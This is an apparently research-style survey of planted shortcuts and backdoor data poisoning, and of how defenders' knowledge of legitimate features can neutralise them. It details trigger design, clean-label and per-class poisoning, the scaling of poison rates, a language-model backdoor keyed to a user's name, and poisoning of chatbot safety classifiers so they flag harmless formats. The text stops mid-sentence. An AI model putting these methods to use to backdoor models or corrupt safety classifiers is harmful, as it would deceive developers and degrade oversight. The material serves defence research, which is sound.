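# Using defender knowledge of legitimate features to neutralize shortcuts planted in training data

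## Planted shortcuts and what a defender can know

An image classifier learns from labelled photographs, so anyone who can alter some of them can influence what it learns. Suppose a neural network is trained to distinguish stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Some of the training photographs show a small yellow square near the bottom of the sign, and every photograph with a square is labelled "speed limit". The square has nothing to do with the sign's meaning, but it predicts the label perfectly, so the network will probably learn to use it. If it does, someone can make the network classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign by sticking a yellow square on it.

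The square is a planted shortcut, a pattern that an attacker adds to training data so that it predicts the label without being a valid reason for it. Many defences against such data poisoning look for traces of the attack, such as training examples that differ oddly from the rest. Others use knowledge of the task. The developer of a traffic-sign reader knows before any attack that shape and lettering, not stickers, determine a sign's meaning, and can try to make the network rely only on shape and lettering. These are then the allowed features, and everything else in the photograph is disallowed.

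In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built almost exactly this classifier. They pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto stop signs in a set of US traffic-sign images and changed the labels of the altered copies to "speed limit". The resulting network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unaltered images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained on clean data, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have alerted its owner. They also photographed a stop sign near their office after sticking a real Post-it on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

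### Why training favours the square

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the labels. The loss doesn't depend on which part of the photograph the network used to produce those outputs. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of research on the problem, networks tend to take a shortcut when it is easier to learn than the relevant features or carries less noise. A square of one fixed colour plausibly meets both conditions, since real signs vary with light, angle and dirt. The survey also cites work in which networks took shortcuts that were no easier to learn, so ease of learning cannot be the whole explanation.

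Training can reward a network for learning a shortcut. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) put a grey swatch of four by four pixels in a random corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The digit determined the swatch's shade in the training images, but the shade was random in the test images. Without swatches, their network scored 98% on the training images and 96% on the test images. With them, it scored 99.6% and 55%. The swatches raised the training score, the only measure that training uses, while making the network much worse on the test images. In another of their datasets, made of tiny colour images, either of two rules sorted the images perfectly, so the labels gave no reason to prefer one, yet the network settled on the same rule at every random restart.

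Training pushes a network more strongly towards a planted shortcut when the attacker also changes labels. Suppose one photograph of a stop sign has an added square and the label "speed limit", while another has no square and the correct label. No rule about shape and lettering fits both, so the network can lower its loss only by using the square or memorising individual photographs. In clean-label poisoning, every altered example keeps a label that looks correct, so the attacker adds squares only to photographs that really show speed-limit signs. Shape and lettering then already explain all the labels, and the network will favour the square only if it is easier to learn. This may partly explain why clean-label attacks typically need more altered examples, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) notes in its classification of attacks. NIST still considers them the more realistic threat because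 attackers often can't control labels. It gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a program file to a threat-intelligence platform but antivirus software assigns the label.

### Accidental and planted shortcuts

Many shortcuts get into training data without anyone planting them. Radiology technicians place a metal token in the corner of the field when they take a chest X-ray, and the tokens often differ between hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of images had a pneumonia label, with X-rays from the National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a randomly drawn positive case ranks above a randomly drawn negative one; guessing gives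 0.5.) A network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from the same two, and 0.815 on images from a third hospital system in Indiana. Skin-cancer data contain a shortcut even closer to the yellow square. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, describe a popular collection in which about half of the benign images show a coloured patch on the skin and none of the cancerous ones do.

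The yellow square differs from the token in that somebody chose it. An attacker can pick a pattern that occurs nowhere in the developer's test data, and can make it hard to see. The token's influence was discovered because the old correlation no longer held in images from a third hospital. Similarly, the models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospital systems. Testing on images from a new hospital or camera is unlikely to reveal a planted square, because ordinary photographs won't contain it. The attacker can also reproduce the pattern at will, using a Post-it to choose which sign the network misreads and when, whereas a token misleads the network about whichever patients happen to come in.

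The distinction between planted and accidental shortcuts is not always sharp, since an attacker can also find an accidental shortcut and exploit it. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, searched normally trained models of program code for tokens that flip a prediction and found that they were prevalent across 44 scenarios. These natural triggers worked less well than injected ones but were harder to tell apart from clean inputs, because they were ordinary identifiers that happened to go with a label in the training data.

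*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses one definition for shortcuts that attackers plant and those that arise without an attacker. Let $F_{\text{input}}$ be the features of an input and $F_{\text{relevant}}$ the subset that may serve as grounds for the decision. A correlation between the label and a feature outside $F_{\text{relevant}}$ is spurious, and a model that bases its decisions on such a correlation has taken a shortcut. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, as when waterbirds mostly appear against water, while others come from how people collected the data. The survey treats a planted pattern as an extreme case of a data-collection artifact. The attacker adds an adversarial feature $f_{\text{adv}}$ to $F_{\text{input}}$ and distorts the sample to create a correlation between $f_{\text{adv}}$ and the label that does not exist in the world. Liu,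 Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, express this difference in probabilities. Every example with the pattern in the poisoned data has the attacker's label, even though the pattern should make no difference to the label in the world.

Both accounts take $F_{\text{relevant}}$ as given, but it cannot be learned from the data. If the task were to classify habitats, the water would be relevant and the bird would be the shortcut. Somebody who understands the task has to decide which features are relevant.

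### Triggers, backdoors and how to measure them

A trigger is a pattern, such as the Post-it on the real stop sign, that activates what the planted shortcut taught the model when added to an input at test time. In image research the trigger is often a small square. *SoK* (2023), a systematic comparison of triggers, used squares of 4% to 8% of the image's width and height. A backdoor is the learned behaviour itself, which stays hidden on ordinary inputs and appears when the trigger is present. For example, the sign reader with a backdoor passes its accuracy test but misreads nine in ten stop signs with a square. One backdoor can have several triggers. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) concerns alternative triggers, which are patterns other than the planted one that activate the same backdoor.

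The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output, 90.3% for the yellow square. Liu and colleagues write it as

$$P\big(f(T(X,Z)) = y_t \;\big|\; Y \neq y_t,\ Z \neq 0\big),$$

where $f$ is the model, $T(X,Z)$ is the input $X$ with trigger $Z$ inserted, $Z \neq 0$ means that a trigger is present, $Y$ is the true class and $y_t$ the class the attacker wants. The condition $Y \neq y_t$ matters. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) defines the rate over all triggered inputs, and some of those may belong to the attacker's class anyway. With ten equally common classes a perfect model with no backdoor would then score 10%, so a low rate means little without the figure for a clean model beside it.

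Research on accidental shortcuts more often reports worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. A bird classifier that is right on 95% of all photographs but on only 60% of landbirds pictured over water would have a worst-group accuracy of 60%, if no other group did worse. Attack success rate is closely related to this measure, because stop signs with yellow squares are also a group, and an attack success rate of 90.3% means that accuracy on that group is at most 9.7%. A developer can collect photographs of landbirds over water, but cannot assemble the triggered group without knowing the trigger.

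### Two attackers

NIST lists the things an attacker may control, including training data, labels, the model, its source code and the inputs at test time. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only known attacks that need control of both training and test data, because the attacker has to insert the pattern into both. Backdoor attackers differ mainly in whether they also run the training.

A data-only attacker can change training examples but not the training procedure. For example, they might upload doctored photographs to a site where a developer later gathers data. A training-controlling attacker runs or alters the procedure itself. Gu and colleagues considered this second kind of attacker, in a scenario where a user sends a network design to an outside company, which returns the trained weights. The user accepts the weights if the network is accurate enough on a private set of test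 images.

| | Data-only attacker | Training-controlling attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Adds or alters some | Adds or alters any |
| Labels | Changes them on altered examples, or leaves them alone (clean-label) | Changes any |
| Loss, learning rate, any added constraint | No control | Full control |
| Finished weights | Influences them only through the data | Can set them by hand |
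| View of the training run | Own examples, and the rest if the dataset is public | Everything, including any guidance the defender supplies |
| Defender's private test images | Does not see them | Does not see them |
| Inputs after deployment | Can add the trigger | Can add the trigger |

An attacker's knowledge is separate from what the attacker can change. Even a data-only attacker may have read about the developer's defence and designed the poisoned examples to get past it, which makes the attack adaptive.

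Where a developer can use knowledge of the task depends on what the attacker controls. If the attacker controls only the data, the developer still runs the training and can build a restriction into it. An attacker who controls the training can leave that restriction out, so the developer can only check the finished network and control the inputs that reach it.

### Four forms of defender knowledge

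To restrict a network to certain features, a developer often needs to measure which features it uses. An attribution is a score for how much each input feature contributed to an output. Ross and colleagues used the input gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one pixel changes slightly. If a small change to the yellow pixels sharply changes the "speed limit" probability, those pixels have a high attribution. They acknowledge that these gradients can be too small to be informative when an input is far from the boundary between two classes. A feature mask marks the disallowed input features for one training example. In their notation, $A_{nd} = 1$ if feature $d$ should be irrelevant to example $n$, and 0 otherwise, so the mask for a digit of 28 by 28 pixels with a corner swatch has 16 ones and 768 zeros. An attribution penalty is a term in the loss that grows when disallowed features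 receive high attribution.

A mask is one way to record a developer's knowledge, which can take several forms. The developer may have a list of forbidden features. For skin images, *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (2022) works with seven annotated artefacts: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink markings and patches. The developer may instead have a list of allowed features, such as the lesion itself, and rule out everything around it.

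Sometimes the developer knows which direction a feature should push a decision. Ross and colleagues describe a model meant to prioritise pneumonia patients, which learned that asthma lowers the risk of readmission. Asthma raises the medical risk, but the asthma patients in the data had done well because they received better care. If the developer lets asthma raise the predicted risk but never lower it, the model can still use the feature without making this error. This constraint gives only partial protection against an attacker, who can still plant a shortcut that pushes the prediction in the permitted direction.

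The remaining form is a verbal description of an unwanted pattern. For example, a developer fine-tuning a language model may suspect that the better-rated answers tend to flatter the user, and can describe that tendency in the training prompts. A mask over individual words would not capture flattery, because it has no fixed position in a text.

An allowed list and a forbidden list can produce the same mask for a given photograph, but they treat features that the developer never thought of differently. In the survey's terms, the attack adds a new feature $f_{\text{adv}}$ to $F_{\text{input}}$. An allowed list $R$ disallows everything in $F_{\text{input}}$ outside $R$, which includes $f_{\text{adv}}$ whatever it looks like, unless the attacker built it out of features in $R$. A forbidden list $D$ disallows $f_{\text{adv}}$ only if it was already in $D$, and the attacker can choose a feature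 that was not. Gu and colleagues also trained sign readers with a picture of a bomb or a flower in place of the yellow square, and these misread 94.2% and 93.7% of triggered stop signs, respectively. A list that forbade only yellow squares would have covered one of the three triggers. A verbal description of an unwanted pattern has the same weakness, though a broad description may cover more patterns.

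A forbidden list can also fail because of how the listed features are detected. To find the patches in skin images automatically, Rieger and colleagues looked for image segments whose colour differed substantially from what they took as typical skin tone. This is adequate for patches that appear by accident, but an attacker who knew the rule could use a skin-coloured patch.

The proviso about $R$ is hard to meet. Gu and colleagues placed the yellow square on the sign itself, so a developer who allowed "the pixels of the sign" and masked out the road and the sky would have allowed the trigger too. Only a list of properties, such as shape and lettering, excludes it, and properties are much harder to mark on a photograph than regions. Zech and colleagues met a related problem by accident. They divided each X-ray into 49 subregions, and on average 35.7 of these were each enough to identify the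 hospital with at least 95% certainty. The figure probably overstates how local the evidence is, because each subregion's score comes from a late layer of the network that takes in a wider area. Still, blanking out the metal token would not have hidden the hospital, and a mask that allowed only the lungs might not have either.

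## How attackers plant shortcuts

Attackers can plant a shortcut by adding a trigger and changing the label, adding a trigger and keeping the correct label, or giving every class in the dataset its own pattern. Whether a list of allowed features excludes a planted pattern depends on the pattern.

### Relabelled examples

The yellow square belongs to the oldest family of attacks, in which the attacker adds a trigger to examples from other classes and relabels them as a chosen class. Gu and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits before they turned to road signs. Their trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. They trained one network for each of the 90 pairs of a true digit and a false label. The error on unaltered digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and every network gave the false label to more than 99.9% of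 the digits with the bright pixel.

In digit networks trained on a related attack, some first-layer filters appeared to detect only the trigger. One of the sign-reading networks had three groups of neurons in a late layer that were active only when the trigger was present. The networks seem to have kept their usual way of processing images and added a separate trigger detector.

In that related attack, Gu and colleagues labelled each triggered digit as the next one up, so that a 3 with the bright pixel became a 4. The network gave the shifted label for more than 99% of triggered test digits. To do this it had to recognise the original digit, so its output depended on both the digit's shape and the trigger. A developer who checked only whether the network used shape would therefore have found nothing wrong.

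The network's detector for the trigger can also remain after retraining. Gu and colleagues took a traffic-sign classifier with a backdoor and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs, as a developer might do with a downloaded network. Its accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. The trigger lowered the accuracy of a network without a backdoor by only 2.5 points.

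The weak point of this family of attacks is that defenders can detect the wrong labels. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) relabelled 100 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then trained a separate classifier on 1,024 clean images and ranked the training set by that classifier's loss. About 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned, and their labels were visibly wrong. A random draw of 300 would contain fewer than one poisoned image on average.

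### Triggers on correctly labelled examples

An attacker can avoid this by poisoning only images that already belong to the target class. Turner and colleagues found that restricting the older attack in this way made it ineffective. About 75 poisoned images (0.15% of the training set) had been enough with relabelling, but when they added the trigger to a quarter of a class (1,250 images) without relabelling, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. They attributed this to the objects in the photographs, which were already enough to predict the labels.

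They then altered the poisoned photographs slightly, making them harder for a network to recognise while a person would still accept the label. With 75 such images, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for half of the classes. The training loss supports their explanation. It was low on the poisoned images, but on the same images without the trigger it stayed high throughout training, so the network was mainly using the trigger to fit their labels.

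An attacker can plant a faint trigger in the training images, which a developer may not notice, and use a more visible version after deployment. Turner and colleagues also trained networks on a faint version of the trigger and tested them with both that version and a fully visible one. When the faint trigger worked more than 20% of the time, the visible one worked almost every time.

Recent attacks need far fewer images. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reached an attack success rate of 95.72% on CIFAR-10 with 20 correctly labelled poisoned images, 0.04% of the training set. Its pattern changed pixel values by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. On IN-100, a 100-class dataset, 520 poisoned images (0.4%) gave a success rate of over 83%. NIST reports that clean-label attacks generally need more altered examples, but these results weaken that rule. None of the 19 existing defences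 that Yang and colleagues tested consistently removed the backdoor without substantially reducing performance.

### A pattern for every class

When Turner and colleagues poisoned all 5,000 images of a class, the network misclassified ordinary test images of that class because it had come to rely entirely on the trigger. An attacker who can alter the whole dataset can produce this effect for every class at once by giving each class its own pattern. The network learns to predict the training labels from these patterns, so the attacker doesn't need to add a trigger at test time to make it fail on ordinary inputs, which lack the patterns.

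Researchers developed most of these methods to protect data. Someone who publishes photographs adds the patterns so that a company that scrapes the photographs cannot train a useful model on them. Researchers call such data "unlearnable". The attacker in this case is the data's owner and the defender is the scraper, but a saboteur could use the same methods on a dataset that a developer has the right to use.

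*Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts* (Evtimov, Covert and colleagues, 2021) tested three kinds of pattern: a few bright pixels, a visible watermark of the class number, and a faint patchwork of lighter and darker squares. On CIFAR-10, changing about 22 of the 3,072 pixel values in each training image kept test accuracy at or below 40%, compared with more than 70% when the training data was unmodified. On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network reached up to 90% accuracy on the altered training images but stayed below 30% on clean ones. Testing on even a small set of clean images would reveal this failure to a developer, but would not reveal a backdoor.

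Other methods in this family compute a separate, nearly invisible perturbation for each image by lengthy optimisation, and their inventors gave different reasons for why they work. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, found a common property. They took the perturbations alone, without the photographs, and gave each one the label of its photograph. They then fitted a linear model, which computes one weighted sum of pixel values per class and picks the class with the largest sum:

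$$\hat{y}(\delta) = \arg\max_k \,\big(w_k^\top \delta + b_k\big),$$

where $\delta$ is a perturbation and $w_k$ and $b_k$ are the weights and offset for class $k$. A set of perturbations is linearly separable by class if some choice of weights gets every label right. For the four attacks that Yu and colleagues examined, the linear model got between 91.5% and 100% right. On the clean photographs it managed 49.9%. The perturbations therefore offer the network a far simpler rule than the photographs do.

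Yu and colleagues tested whether this property is enough for an attack to work by generating random patterns that were unrelated to the photographs but easy for a linear model to sort by class. Generating them took under three seconds, while earlier methods needed hours on the larger datasets. A network trained on CIFAR-10 with these patterns classified 13.54% of clean test images correctly, compared with 94.69% when trained without them and 10% for guessing.

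The patterns do this damage only when they appear in almost every image of a class. When Yu and colleagues altered every image of one class, accuracy on that class fell to 2.7% but stayed at 94.7% on the others. When they altered a random 80% of images across all classes, the network scored 86.3%, almost the same as a network trained on the unaltered 20% alone (86.5%). The network still learned what the objects look like from the clean images, and it learned almost nothing more from the altered ones.

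In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) showed that such an attack can also work when the perturbations are not linearly separable. A linear model classified one effective method's perturbations with only 39.58% accuracy, below the 53.88% it reached on clean photographs. The researchers also found that networks can learn useful features besides the shortcut. When they kept the features a network had learned from altered data and retrained only its last layer on 5,000 clean images, test accuracy reached 69.99% for one dataset, compared with 35.97% using an untrained network's features. For another dataset, the learned features were no better than untrained ones, so the damage varies considerably between methods.

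A simple shortcut can also be simple to find. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* uses this to recognise altered datasets: that 2023 paper reports that a linear network can fit them, whereas it fits only 46.53% of clean CIFAR-10. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues went further and removed the shortcut. They fitted a linear model to the altered images and subtracted from each image its component along the directions that the model used,

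$$x_r = x - QQ^\top x,$$

where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions. Networks could then learn from datasets with one linearly separable pattern per class. The method needs no knowledge of the task, but it only works against patterns that a linear model can find, and it presumably removes some useful information as well.

A defender who wants to list these patterns must account for their variety. *SoK: Unlearnability and Unlearning for Model Dememorization* (2026), a review of 187 works, sorts methods by the source of the perturbation: a model's training error, its internal representations, or the distribution of the data itself. It reserves the word "shortcut" for patterns that need no gradients from a model. It lists eight such methods, including that of Yu and colleagues, and seven of the eight use one pattern per class. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022)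 changes very few pixels. Another method blurs each class differently, adding no object or mark to the image. A text method plants patterns in the training data of language models, and others work on speech and three-dimensional scans. The review also notes that ordinary preprocessing can remove many protective perturbations, and that adversarial training (training on inputs altered to mislead the model) can suppress them.

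### Why a small share of the data is enough

Backdoors need much less of the dataset, often under 1%. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, explain this with a model simple enough to solve exactly. The inputs of two classes form two clouds of points, centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with Gaussian noise around each centre. The attacker takes a share $\pi$ of one class, shifts those points by $\alpha$ in a trigger direction $v$, and gives them the other class's label. A single neuron then learns to distinguish the classes by the sign of

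$$f(x) = w^\top x + \frac{\beta}{2}\,(u^\top x)^2 + c.$$

The first term is a weighted sum of the input values. The second term, which represents a feature the network has learned, is the square of the input's component along one direction $u$. In the linear regime, $\beta$ stays at zero and the neuron is an ordinary linear classifier. In the feature-learning regime, $u$ points along the trigger (after a correction for the shape of the noise) and training determines $\beta$.

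The difference between the regimes lies in how strongly a trigger pushes $f$ towards the attacker's class. In the linear regime, training tilts $w$ along the trigger direction by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$. A triggered test input lies $\alpha$ further along that direction, so the push is proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. With feature learning, $\beta$ grows in proportion to $\pi\alpha^2$ and multiplies the square of a measurement that is itself proportional to $\alpha$, so the push is proportional to $\pi\alpha^4$. An attacker who wants the same success rate from fewer examples has to keep that product constant, which gives

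$$\alpha_{\text{linear}} \propto \pi^{-1/2}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{feature}} \propto \pi^{-1/4}.$$

An attacker who cuts the poisoned share by a factor of 100 therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong against a linear model, but only about three times as strong against one that learns features. The term in $\beta$ is a simple mathematical analogue of the trigger detectors that Gu and colleagues found in their networks. Accuracy on clean inputs changes only in proportion to $\pi^2$, so testing on clean data reveals almost no sign of the attack when $\pi$ is small. The attack success rate has a ceiling below 100% in both regimes, because noise along the direction that separates the classes makes the attack fail on some triggered inputs.

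Seddik and Seddik checked the formulas on simulated data with the averages and spread of real image classes. For handwritten 3s and 8s, with 1% of one class poisoned and $\alpha = 1$, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without. They also trained a full network with features that could change and with features that were nearly frozen. At every poisoned share, the attack needed a weaker trigger when the features could change.

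The exact results depend on strong assumptions: Gaussian noise, a single neuron trained on squared error with unlimited data, and a trigger direction statistically unrelated to the difference between the classes. Seddik and Seddik also set $u$ to its best value for the attacker instead of training it, although in their simulations a trained $u$ reached 60% to 95% of the maximum overlap with the trigger. All the poisoned examples have changed labels, so the scaling may not hold for clean-label attacks.

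They connect the result to experiments in which the number of documents needed to poison a language model stayed nearly constant as the training corpus grew. The formula fits this only loosely, because if the number of poisoned documents is constant, doubling the corpus halves $\pi$, and the attacker would still need a trigger about 19% stronger.

### When clean data helps the attacker

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, reported cases in which adding clean examples to a poisoned dataset made the backdoor much stronger. They took a small network that already classified handwritten digits and fine-tuned it on 500 poisoned images of digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. The training set also contained correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. To see how far the backdoor spread, they put the patch on test images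 of 5, 6, 8 and 9, digits they had never poisoned in training.

| Added to the 500 poisoned digits | Patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s classified as 7 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.8% |
| 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4, without the trigger | 60.5% |
| 9,000 more correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s | 6.2% |

The network with the added digits from 0 to 4 classified at most 0.3% of unpatched test digits as a 7. The trigger almost always worked on patched digits from 0 to 4, with or without the clean data, but the clean data affected whether the backdoor extended to other digits.

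Clarke and colleagues attribute this to an ambiguity in the poisoned examples. Every image labelled 7 shows both a low digit and a patch, so the network can learn to predict the label from either. When the training data also includes clean low digits with their correct labels, only the patch reliably predicts a 7. Adding more 5s and 9s does not resolve the ambiguity, which would explain why it didn't help.

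The same happened in a language model. Clarke and colleagues had a copy of the model, with instructions to answer in German, write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. After they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, it answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't. A simple regression gives the share $L$ of the behaviour that the trigger comes to produce as

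$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)},$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples and $q$, between 0 and 1, is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ stand for the resistance of training to blaming the task and the trigger respectively, with $a$ much smaller than $c$. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L \approx 0.03$, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean ones gives $L \approx 0.76$.

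The regression does not explain why large amounts of poison sometimes work without clean data, as happened in one of the two small language models tested. Clarke and colleagues also did not test pretraining. Still, the result matters for anyone who screens data in batches, because a batch that has no effect in a trial run may plant a backdoor when combined with the rest of the data. Most developers would unintentionally supply the clean examples needed for contrast, just as a dataset of road signs contains plenty of clean stop signs.

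### Triggers that ordinary users supply

A planted shortcut can also use a feature that is common in ordinary inputs. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied safety classifiers, which flag harmful requests to a chatbot. Poisoning at most 1% of the training data taught the classifiers to label inputs "unsafe" because of harmless surface features. One classifier flagged every harmless multiple-choice question in the test set, and another flagged every harmless question written in JSON, a common data format. Classifiers trained without poison flagged about 0% of harmless questions in any format.

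The poisoning mostly affected questions with the targeted feature. The classifier poisoned against JSON flagged fewer than 8% of questions in any other format, though the one poisoned against multiple-choice questions also flagged about 23% of questions in YAML, another data format. Results were similar on questions from a different exam collection, so the classifiers had learned the format rather than the content. Huang and colleagues could also target subjects and names. Across five subjects, poisoned classifiers flagged 77.8% of harmless questions on the targeted subject and 4.7% on others. A classifier poisoned against the name "ChatGPT" flagged 95% of harmless queries that mentioned it, but fewer than 12% of those about two rival chatbots.

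In this case the attacker doesn't need to do anything after training, because ordinary users supply the trigger whenever they paste in JSON. Using such a common trigger also makes the shortcut easier to discover than one triggered by a yellow square, if the developer's test set contains enough harmless requests in the targeted format.

### Which patterns a defender can separate

For a defender who relies on allowed features, the labels matter less than how the pattern relates to those features. A bright pixel in the corner of a digit is equally easy to blank out whether the label is right or wrong. A pattern is separable from the allowed features if the defender can discard it and keep them. With $T(x,Z)$ again standing for the input $x$ with pattern $Z$ inserted, the defender needs an operation $r$ such that

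$$r(T(x,Z)) = r(x)$$

for every input, while $r(x)$ still contains enough to determine the right label. The defender has to choose $r$ from knowledge of the task, without having seen $Z$. This is a different property from linear separability by class, which concerns how easily a model can learn the pattern. The patterns of Yu and colleagues are linearly separable by class, but they cover the whole photograph, including the object that the network should recognise.

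| Pattern | What the defender could do | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bright pixel in the corner of a digit | Blank the corners | Nothing, if digits never reach them |
| JSON formatting of a request | Convert every request to plain text | Little, unless the structure carries meaning |
| Yellow square on a stop sign | Keep only the sign's outline and lettering | Colour, and whatever the extraction gets wrong |
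| Faint pattern or blur over a whole photograph | Smooth all photographs heavily | Fine detail, which some tasks need |
| Subject of a request to a chatbot | Nothing satisfactory | The subject is part of what makes a request harmful |

Further down the table, the planted pattern is harder to remove without harming the allowed features because it shares more with them. In the first row, the two occupy different places, so a feature mask can separate them. The yellow square and the sign occupy the same place and differ only in their properties. In the last row, the shortcut uses a property that the classifier legitimately needs, so no $r$ can remove the shortcut and keep that property. Triggers made of natural objects can cause the same problem in images.

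Even a perfect $r$ leaves wrong labels in place. If a developer removes the yellow square from a poisoned photograph, the result is a plain stop sign labelled "speed limit". The network can no longer learn the trigger from it, but may memorise the photograph or become slightly worse at recognising stop signs. With 75 wrong labels among 50,000, the harm is probably small. In a clean-label attack the label is correct, so removing a separable trigger leaves at worst an image that is somewhat hard to recognise.

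## What knowledge of legitimate features can rule out in principle

A developer who blanks the corners of digit images has to know that digits never reach the corners. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argued in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that searching the training data for signs of a trigger without such knowledge cannot work in general. A trigger is one more feature that predicts a label, and nothing in the data marks it as planted.

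### Triggers that look like ordinary features

Khaddaj and colleagues generated pictures of hats and pasted them onto photographs of cats in ImageNet, without changing the labels. The trained network was then more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a photograph of something else. Each altered training image shows a correctly labeled cat in a hat and could almost be a genuine photograph, so it is unclear why a detector should flag it.

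Their other example needs no poisoning. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph of something else can make an ordinarily trained network classify it as "tennis ball", one of ImageNet's classes. Earlier researchers had found the same effect with deer antlers on CIFAR-10.

An attacker can also change only the labels and leave the images unaltered. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, searched ImageNet and Open Images, another large photograph collection, for objects that often appear alongside many others. If enough photographs of tables also show a pencil, an attacker can make the pencil a trigger by relabelling those photographs as "chair". Networks trained on such relabelled photographs behaved like networks trained on photographs that researchers had staged.

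Statisticians have long had methods for learning from data that an adversary has partly corrupted, but these methods assume something about the clean data, such as that it follows a bell curve. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

Even a perfect description of clean data would not guarantee that a defender detects poisoning. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) considers a detector that has the whole training set and knows the exact distribution of clean examples. It only has to decide whether an attacker has replaced some of the examples, and the poisoned examples follow a very different distribution from the clean ones. If the number of possible examples is infinite, every such detector does no better than a coin toss against some attack. If it is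 finite, the training set needed for detection grows roughly with the square root of that number. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, an error rate of 10% would require more than $10^{3697}$ training images. Intuitively, the attacker can draw the poison from a tiny, arbitrary subset of the images that might have occurred anyway, so the poison looks normal until images start to repeat.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors can work against particular attacks. They conclude that a detector has to assume something about the attacker or the data. They also complain that almost all published defences were tested only on models with backdoors, so nobody knows how often these defences falsely flag clean models.

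### Natural backdoors

False alarms are hard to define when clean models have triggers too. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 normally trained models from the internet for natural backdoors. These are fixed changes that push most inputs into a chosen class, although a person would still see the original class. The team found 315, with at least one in every model, while the best of the existing scanners they tried found 65.

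Some of these triggers were very small. A patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, under 1% of the image, made one network assign 93.82% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to the same class. Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews flipped 90% of a language model's sentiment predictions, perhaps because people who dislike a film mention rotten tomatoes.

Tao and colleagues traced the problem mainly to the datasets. They built triggers using three CIFAR-10 networks and tried them on networks with other designs, where most still worked more than 70% of the time. Defences against planted backdoors did poorly. One defence flags inputs whose label stays unusually stable when they are blended with other images. It caught at least 80% of triggered images on only 3 of 20 ImageNet networks. Tao and colleagues attribute this to natural triggers exploiting features that the network also uses for ordinary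 images.

The count of 315 depends on a broad definition. It includes triggers that replace half of a photograph with part of an object from another class. These succeeded 99.95% of the time on CIFAR-10. Tao and colleagues find this success rate unsurprising, and a person might change their answer too. The smaller patches and single words are better evidence that clean training produces exploitable shortcuts.

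### What defences assume instead

Khaddaj and colleagues sorted existing defences by the assumption on which each relies.

| Assumption | What the defence does | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples lie apart from clean ones in the network's internal representations | Removes the outliers | An attacker who knows this can make the poisoned examples blend in |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small size | Searches for patterns of that form | The attacker uses something else, such as a hat |
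| Poisoned examples do not help a model with clean ones | Discards examples that do not help with the rest | Correctly labelled poisoned examples can help |
| Features found in many examples are enough for good accuracy | Trains separate models on separate parts of the data, so that a few poisoned examples cannot change the outcome | Many useful features are rare, so the guarantee covers only a few poisoned examples |

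They then proposed an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature $\phi$ as any function that returns 1 if an input has some property and 0 if not. Its support is the set of training examples that have the property,

$$\Phi(S) = \{(x,y) \in S : \phi(x) = 1\},$$

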